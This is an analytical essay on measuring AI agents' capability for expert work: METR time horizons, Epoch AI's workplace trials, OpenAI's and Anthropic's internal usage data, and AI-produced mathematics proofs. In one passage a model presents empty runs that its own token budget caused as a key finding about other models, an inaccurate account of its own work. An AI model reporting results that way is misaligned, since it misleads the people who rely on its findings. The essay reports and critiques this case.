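The people whose work METR times know their field but have never seen the project before, so they are closer to new hires than to experienced staff. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own programming tasks. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour horizon would mean two to eight hours of work for someone who already knew the project.

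This matters for expert-competitive work because much of a professional's value lies in such knowledge. Anna's adviser may remember why she moved out of the condo, while a contractor would have to find out. An agent with good notes from earlier work might make up for some of this missing knowledge, but a test that starts every task afresh can't measure how much.

METR's tasks also come with clearer instructions than most clients give. They have definite goals and rarely involve other people. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. At a given length, agents did worse on the messier tasks, though their performance improved over time at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so these results don't show that the trend would be the same for work with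 no clear end point.

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A critic writing for Transformer, an AI news publication, doubts that these other fields provide independent support. Many of the figures for how long the tasks take people are guesses by those who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their models to do well on the same tests. These are good reasons to give less weight to the agreement between fields, but not to dismiss the growth within any one field. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on AI companies' own work are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

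Automatic scoring leaves out whatever a program can't check. Code can pass all its tests and still be so badly organised that no maintainer would accept it. METR reports that success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update includes a few tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing an evaluation for METR's staff to use. These designs have no answer key, so the staff had to read each one and judge its quality.

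## Trials and usage records from real workplaces

Organisations judge open-ended work every day, because whoever asked for a chart or a research plan has to decide whether to use it. The research group Epoch AI has used such judgements to test how much of its staff's work AI models could take over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anson Ho, a senior researcher, tried to hand over his own job to AI agents in February 2026. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected them to succeed by the end of the decade. According to Epoch AI's account of that first attempt, the idea was to pick work that people do regularly, see how well AI does it, and keep checking.

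The larger trial, published in October, covers five categories of work, with tasks that include planning research, running a pilot experiment, analysing data and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch marks each deliverable against a rubric of what it expects from an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top average score, 65%.

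Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. Two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

### Why 65% is a rejected deliverable

Epoch's score is the share of criteria a model meets, not the share of deliverables Epoch would accept. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these deliverables if an employee had submitted it. If a research plan meets 13 of 20 criteria, the reviewer doesn't know in advance which seven are missing, so she has to check all 20 and then do the missing work herself. That work may also be the hardest part. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them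 into experiments someone could run.

A single failure can also make the rest of the work misleading. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other AI models. It set too low a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them.

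The mistake could have a large effect on the results. If the tested models had answered 78 out of 100 questions and got 60 right, counting the blanks as errors would give them a score of 60%. With enough room to answer, they might have scored up to 82%. More than a fifth of the results were blank, which was a clear sign of the problem, and an experienced researcher would probably have checked the settings first. GPT-6 Astra had the evidence to fix the error but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who read only the finished write-up could easily have believed the finding.

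The failure on the graphics task was less dangerous. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model crammed too much information into its chart. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that depended on judgement or on picking up a pattern from examples.

Epoch dropped one step of a task, basic chart-making, from the trial because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work, and the occasional bad chart is acceptable because a person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right and ask for another if it isn't.

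Dropping a task that models can do also lowers the average score. If chart-making had stayed as a sixth category with a score of 100%, the top average would have been about 71%. A trial that removes each task once AI can do it will always show models falling short, however much work they take over. The list of tasks Epoch has removed is therefore as informative as the score.

The trial has other limits. Epoch is one small research organisation, and its staff decide what counts as good work. The employee standard is what Epoch expects of finished work, and even a good employee's first draft may not meet it. But the people judging the deliverables knew what the work was for, which outside graders rarely do.

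### OpenAI's research intern

Unlike a trial, which covers a few tasks chosen in advance, a company's records cover whatever its staff asked agents to do. In September 2026, OpenAI published such records for its research organisation and announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

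This definition is weaker than the working definition of expert-competitive because a person directs the intern and OpenAI doesn't say how often the intern must succeed. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents write.

The company's second report, *The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete delegated tasks without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates for two task lengths, measured by the time a person would need.

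| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This gap is wider than the one between March and October. A manager would learn more from a task's type than from the average success rate for tasks of its length.

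Agents can be very useful at these success rates. The September report describes teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. Researchers were apparently getting enough help from agents to ask colleagues less often.

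In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of the team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that the agents save them more than a little time.

Running time is a poor measure of how much work the agents do. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and *The Rundown AI* gives an average of 5.7 per researcher in the later report. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds more to the total than one that solves the problem in ten minutes, so the earlier figure is not equivalent to three additional researchers, though it may sound that way, as Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

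The later report also includes interviews, in which researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. These are recollections about a few ideas, but they suggest the agents' role was already changing from one model to the next.

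### How OpenAI decides what counts as success

OpenAI's researchers don't grade every task they delegate. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorted the records into successes and failures. The analysis included only tasks with a known outcome, and the chart of success over time left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could move the success rate in either direction. If 30 of every 100 tasks had an uncertain outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 70, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The missing tasks are also unlikely to be typical, because a research idea may take months to prove good or bad, whereas a program crash is easy to record. The known outcomes therefore probably overrepresent work that is easiest to check, where AI models tend to do best.

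The classifier could also overrate the work, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge did. Success is easier to judge when later events show whether the work succeeded, but the classifier could still count a program that runs with a hidden fault as a success.

The September report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that agents and people together succeeded on at least 70% of these tasks. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, but it shows how much higher the success rate can be when tasks completed with human help are included.

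Some of these interventions were probably unnecessary. A researcher might have corrected a mistake the agent was about to fix, or might have changed her mind about what she wanted. To find out how often agents need help, someone would have to withhold it and see what happened, but a company that wants the work finished has little reason to do that.

### When people change what they delegate

The unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If people learn what an agent is good at and give it more of that work, its success rate rises even when the agent stays the same.

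An agent that succeeds on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones has an overall success rate of 24% if only one in ten of the tasks researchers delegate to it is routine. If they later delegate a mix that is 65% routine, the rate rises to 46%. This is almost exactly the improvement that OpenAI reports, even though the agent in this example has not changed.

The bias can also run the other way, because people who trust an agent may give it harder work. Suppose an old agent succeeded on 52% of its tasks, four in five of which were routine. A new agent is better at both routine and hard tasks, succeeding on 70% and 40% of them, but only one in five of its tasks is routine. Its overall success rate is 46%, lower than the old agent's.

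Some evidence suggests that people are giving AI more ambitious tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) analyses records from Codex users inside and outside OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's September report also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

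Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, since a nine-hour request can't lower the success rate for three-hour tasks. But three-hour tasks also differ in difficulty, as the gap between monitoring and serving code shows. I expect more ambitious requests hid some of the agents' progress, but we can't tell from the published rates which bias was larger. Newer models also do better on fixed tasks in benchmarks and Epoch's trials, so changes in what people delegate are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

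### Faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights each task by the human working time it represents. *The Rundown AI* adds that the measure relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Under the working definition, that decision might count as part of the engineer's own job. But in other cases Claude could complete most of a task and still need a person to repair a good deal of the work, so 26% is not a rate of unaided success.

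METR studied how AI affected Anthropic's progress as a whole. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

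METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

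METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have Anthropic progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without AI.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material, but it says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's choice of interpretation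 without seeing the alternatives.

The redactions matter more because Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private, although its public statement was consistent with the private figures. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic also put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

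In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Some readers drew a much larger conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, less than a year away. The assessment gives reason to take fast progress seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can do research without people. A company could double its pace with agents that only draft code and monitor experiments, if those tasks had been holding its researchers back, and every project might still need a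 person to choose the question and catch mistakes.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

On METR's benchmark, the best models have a 50% time horizon of about a working week. Naam argues that records from actual workplaces show very different results, particularly at an 80% success rate. The records are OpenAI's November report and the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google published figures on how its AI performs inside the company.

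To estimate the benchmark horizon, Naam converts models' ECI scores to METR's scale. On that scale, the best models available on 1 September have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times the workplace horizon Naam gives for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so the workplace horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compares each company's records with benchmark estimates for matching models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is further off than these matched estimates, with ratios of 111 and 114.

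Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's November update gives this some support. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Twelve minutes is close to what OpenAI's published success rates imply, though it may seem short for agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If we treat the two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), a logistic curve like METR's gives the horizons below. For comparison, the last column shows the benchmark horizon assuming the same curve shape as GPT-5's, as in the earlier table on high success rates.

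| Success rate | OpenAI's tasks, March | OpenAI's tasks, October | METR's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 7.3 hours |

The workplace curve is so shallow that agents fail fairly often even on short tasks. The gap between workplace and benchmark is therefore wider at an 80% success rate (about 27-fold in this table) than at 50% (18-fold). Naam chose 80%, which makes the gap look larger but is also more relevant to anyone who wants to stop checking an agent's work.

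For a task of three eight-hour days, the same curve predicts unaided success about 17% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because such a task is far beyond those in the published bands. But it suggests that OpenAI's "research intern" can do some tasks of a few days without help, and would fail or need help on most of them.

### How much the replies explain

Naam's essay lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the ECI is unsuitable for estimating time horizons. It mixes different abilities, and a model can be much better at some than at others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. METR's original tasks are mostly technical computer work, so a strong score in mathematics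 could make Astra's estimated horizon too long.

This objection weakens Naam's largest ratios. A 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of 7.3 to 12.9 hours, depending on the shape of the curve, so 26.7 hours looks two to four times too long. Using the shorter horizons lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 36 and 64. But the index explains little of the smaller ratio of 33. If Naam used the same 12-minute workplace horizon for that comparison, the benchmark estimate was about 6.6 hours, slightly below METR's range.

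Errors in METR's human times don't remove the gap either, because the 2.3-fold error ErnestScribbler considered would only reduce a 33-fold gap to a 14-fold one.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' records would be weak evidence about the best AI systems. Comparing each company with its own models answers most of this objection. It cuts Naam's ratios by a factor of about four, which is the most that one company's lead could explain. A gap of more than 30-fold remains at both OpenAI and Google.

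Anthropic's agents could still have a longer workplace horizon than the others. The company's 26% figure can't show this because it counts supervised work, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Such a lead would matter a great deal for forecasts of what AI can do next, but it would not explain why OpenAI's agents do so much worse at work than on a benchmark.

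The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers can remove a task that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to analyse data it has no permission to open, or to speed up a program that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. Even a perfect agent would fail at these tasks. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed at more than 80% of them, and even the most capable agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero.

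A slightly smaller share of impossible tasks can have almost the same effect. If 19% of the work tasks given to an agent with the 40-hour benchmark horizon were impossible, it would have to succeed on almost 99% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's curve reaches that rate at a task length of about 11 minutes, so the impossible tasks alone would reduce the agent's 80% horizon from 7.3 hours to roughly what Naam found.

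But the same agent would then succeed on about 73% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46%. Almost half of the tasks would have to be impossible to lower the rate that far, which is hard to believe because researchers chose to delegate them. Impossible tasks can therefore explain much of the gap at 80% success but only a small part of the gap at 50%.

A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure the hours probably explains more. METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time a researcher who already knows the code would need. If so, METR's 40 hours would be equivalent to the two to eight hours given earlier for people who know the project. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's records is about two hours, at the bottom of this range.

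Together, the two explanations fit the records fairly well. If OpenAI's researchers are ten times as fast as newcomers and 13% of the tasks they delegate are impossible, an agent with METR's 40-hour horizon would succeed on about 50% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 37% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The reported rates are 46% and 35%. The agent's 80% horizon would be 12 minutes. Nobody has measured the share of impossible tasks, and other combinations would fit too, including some involving messy instructions or unnecessary interventions. But the example shows that the benchmark and the workplace records can both be roughly right.

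Naam's practical point still holds given this explanation. A company that wants to replace an experienced researcher needs an agent that can match someone who knows the project, so the shorter workplace hours are what matter. A manager who read "40 hours" and gave the agent a week of a senior engineer's work would usually be disappointed.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening has weaker support. In the table, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grows. But the 80% figures depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either band. If agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, nearly twice as long as in March, and at 37% it would have been less than 10 minutes, shorter than in March. A change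 in the tasks that researchers delegate could easily shift the success rate by two percentage points.

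## New results in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Epoch AI's staff had to read the models' work to judge its quality. In mathematics, a computer program can do much of this checking, and a proof is correct or incorrect regardless of who wrote it. Mathematics and theoretical computer science (the study of how many steps a computation needs) are therefore the clearest cases of AI creating knowledge.

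In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. On 6 October, the company published 372 more results from an unreleased model. OpenAI says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost every one of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

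### What Lean checks

Lean is a language for writing proofs as code. A user writes the theorem and the steps of its proof, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The proof's length and how strange it looks to a mathematician don't affect the result.

But Lean can only check the statement that somebody typed in. In *Star Fleet Math*, a collection of proofs by AI agents, Snyder gives an example from Erdős's list of problems. The problem starts with three whole numbers, no two of which share a factor, and all the products of their powers. Erdős asked whether every large enough integer is a sum of distinct products of this kind, none of which divides another. With 2, 3 and 5, one such sum is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10.

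The listed wording allows all three numbers to equal 1, in which case the only product is 1 and the answer is trivially no. Snyder's Lean version requires each number to be greater than 1, which is almost certainly what Erdős meant. Lean would also have accepted a proof of the trivial answer, so a person had to choose the right version. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, has had to make many such choices because Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly.

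This gap matters most when results arrive in bulk. Of the 372 October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, about 5% of the total. Comparing two statements is still far less work than reading a long proof, and many specialists will do it for a famous problem.

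Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is valuable. For the three results below, mathematicians and computer scientists had already established that value by spending decades on the problems.

### The local smoothing conjecture

In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Waves from many directions can pile up at one point, but the conjecture implies that extreme focusing lasts only a short time, so the peaks are usually much lower than at the moment of strongest focus. It also implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, the second of which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle.

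Guth, Wang and Zhang had already proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl had proved Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, and the other two conjectures with it. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) identifies the key step as a new auxiliary equation that was not part of the original problem.

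OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. It contacted outside experts only after that, and they advised it to publish the AI-generated proof directly. People chose the problem and the form of the release, but no outside mathematician had to repair the argument before publication. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that other people still have to turn into understanding.

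### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. As Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) explains, a fast method for small matrices also gives one for large matrices, because you can cut a large matrix into blocks and treat each block as a single entry. With Strassen's method, doubling n multiplies the work by seven, so the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

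The matrix multiplication exponent is the lowest exponent that any method can approach. The table shows what different exponents mean. It omits constant factors, which can be very large in practice.

| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 1,000 | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 billion | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 260 million | 7 times |
| Best known before October 2026 | 2.37 | 13 million | 5.2 times |
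| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 5.6 million | 4.8 times |
| Long-standing conjecture | 2 | 1 million | 4 times |

OpenAI's model first produced a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, which the company published in early October. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. By the end of the month, Shpilka (2026) had written a guide for other specialists, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

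On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Such a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas finding one fast method is enough to prove that one exists. The accompanying machine-checked proof is only partial, as Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so specialists still have reason to read the rest.

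The problem had been famous for 57 years, so choosing it took little judgement. After the model found its method, Pass and Shpilka made the result easier to trust and use.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³. Nobody had improved either exponent in decades. Researchers came to assume that neither could be improved, and they used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems must be hard.

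*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both conjectures by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is negligible, because a list would need about 10^376 numbers before the new 3SUM exponent halved the number of steps. The result matters because a whole field had built on these conjectures.

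The algorithm came from an internal Anthropic model. An employee was using the model to study open problems in cryptography. He or she asked it to verify and improve some constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. With no human input, it wrote 16 million tokens in the session, roughly the length of 120 novels.

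The central idea is a way to compute only selected entries of a matrix product. Computing those entries one at a time is slow, and so is computing the whole product. The model took a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and kept only the operations that contribute to the selected entries. This works because the method uses an algebraic identity with many zeros. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

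Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They published essentially the same algorithm, but presented it differently and changed its numerical settings. They also replaced the model's argument for connecting it to other problems with known arguments. Researchers had originally designed these to show that problems were hard, but here they carry the speed-up from one problem to the next. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also developed a version that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute three more conjectures. They say they could have lowered the exponents slightly further, but focused on a simpler presentation.

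After the paper was finished, another Anthropic model wrote Lean proofs of the main results, including both headline exponents and the earlier theorems they depend on. The Lean proofs don't cover some parts of the paper, such as the versions for real numbers, which rely on human checking.

Of the three results, this one gives the best evidence that a model can choose a problem. The employee chose the topic and the task, but the model moved to the more important question of whether the assumption behind the constructions was true. That question followed naturally from the task, since anyone verifying a construction should test its assumptions, but many experts would have done only what they were asked.

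### Thirty-two of the top hundred

Three results could be lucky exceptions, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2 December 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a single year was four.

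Ranking problems by mentions is a reasonable way to avoid choosing them after the fact to suit AI. But it favours conjectures that many papers use or discuss, which are not necessarily the hardest or deepest. The problems also aren't independent. If the list has separate entries for local smoothing, restriction and Kakeya, then one proof accounts for three of the 32. Even allowing generously for this overlap, the pace is far above anything in the earlier record.

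The post also tests the common view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This view is plausible because a computer can try millions of candidates and needs only one success to refute a conjecture. The early news seemed to support it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* describes two conjectures, 30 and 153 years old, that were disproved within eight days in July 2026.

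Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Neither set shows AI depending on counterexamples more than people do. The distinction between counterexamples and proofs can also mislead. The matrix multiplication result refutes the conjecture that the exponent is 2, but through a proof about all possible methods.

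### How independent were the models?

The evidence of independence is good for the proof search itself. The Anthropic model worked alone for its whole session, and almost all the October results needed only one prompt. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs for the ten earlier results it published in August, but its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the arguments came from the model. Under the working definition, translating a finished proof into Lean counts as checking, not steering.

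These successes came with many more failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of about 9%, or about 6% counting only the 63% of results that were full solutions. A tax firm couldn't use an adviser with that record, but it is extraordinary in mathematics, because no person had solved these problems and Lean can separate good attempts from bad ones without a specialist reading them.

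Failures also make each success more expensive. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of one result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the full cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000, still much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

It is harder to say how many of the ideas were new. Henry Yuen proved part of a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and left the rest open, and an OpenAI model later proved the rest. Yuen noted in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the model's proof started where his paper stopped, and that it used techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew collectively. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of the October proofs, on problems that he thought could hardly be more different. He still called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs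 and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Most human mathematics also combines known ideas in new places, so reusing known ideas doesn't count against the models as experts.

Lean does not record where an idea came from, and this has already caused a dispute. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of taking up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the proof would be just as correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model worked unaided.

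Some of the most famous results came from people working with AI. Alpöge, by then an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November while working with internal Claude models. djbinder says the recent wave includes both solutions by AI and solutions by people with heavy AI assistance. The figure of 32 therefore measures how much mathematics has changed, but is only an upper limit on what AI did alone.

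### New questions and new theory

People posed almost all the problems in this wave. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were already open, and the local smoothing conjecture was 35 years old. A research mathematician also has to decide what to ask next. Someone quoted in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) says scientists have to work out "the fruitful directions to follow".

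The search for unusual elliptic curves shows the difference between solving a given problem and finding such a direction. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A line through two points with rational coordinates usually meets the curve at a third rational point, so a few points can generate infinitely many. The rank of the curve is the number of independent points in such a starting set. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun set a new record with a curve of rank at least 29.

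Epoch AI's collection of open problems whose answers a program can check includes finding elliptic curves of large rank. Such problems are well suited to AI because an agent can try many candidates and discard the failures. But a new record would not settle the main question, which is whether ranks have a limit. A single curve only shows that any limit is at least as high as that curve's rank. Answering the question will probably take a new idea about all elliptic curves rather than a better search.

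Some evidence suggests that AI systems can produce ideas that are useful beyond one problem. A week after OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof may turn out to be equally useful. In both cases, though, the new tool came from solving a problem that people had set. None of the results described here began with a conjecture that an AI system proposed and mathematicians then thought worth pursuing.

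Theory-building is also easy to undervalue because theorems usually get the credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former mathematician, describes his second-best theorem. The proof took only a few pages once he had the right preliminaries, which had required most of the creative work. A test that gave an AI system his finished definitions and asked for the proof would not measure that work.

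The supply of good questions may therefore become a limit. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a warning that fruitful open problems are now "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Solving a problem often raises others. In the 3SUM paper, for example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams ask whether a similar method could decide faster than before whether any three of n points lie on one line. An AI system that could pick out such questions itself would do more of a mathematician's job than one that has to be given them.

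### Why understanding is part of the job

Mathematicians use proofs to learn why something is true, as well as whether it is. Yuen presumed that the proof of his old problem was correct, since Lean had checked it, but expected to need time to digest it. He found the document describing the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque", and did not yet have much from the proof to use in his next paper.

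Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, makes a similar argument about the October release. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 could do new things with the ideas, some of them practical. He makes an exception for the case where people are content to leave understanding and application to AI as well. If one AI system can build on another's proof, progress could continue without human readers, but people would have to take more and more of it on trust.

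People still do much of the explaining. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The company asked three specialists to lead the effort to verify and explain the disproof. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis.

Explaining a result well takes skill. Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew which existing results to connect the algorithm to, and what to leave out so that others could follow it. If mathematicians expect this of a paper, writing one takes more than a correct proof.

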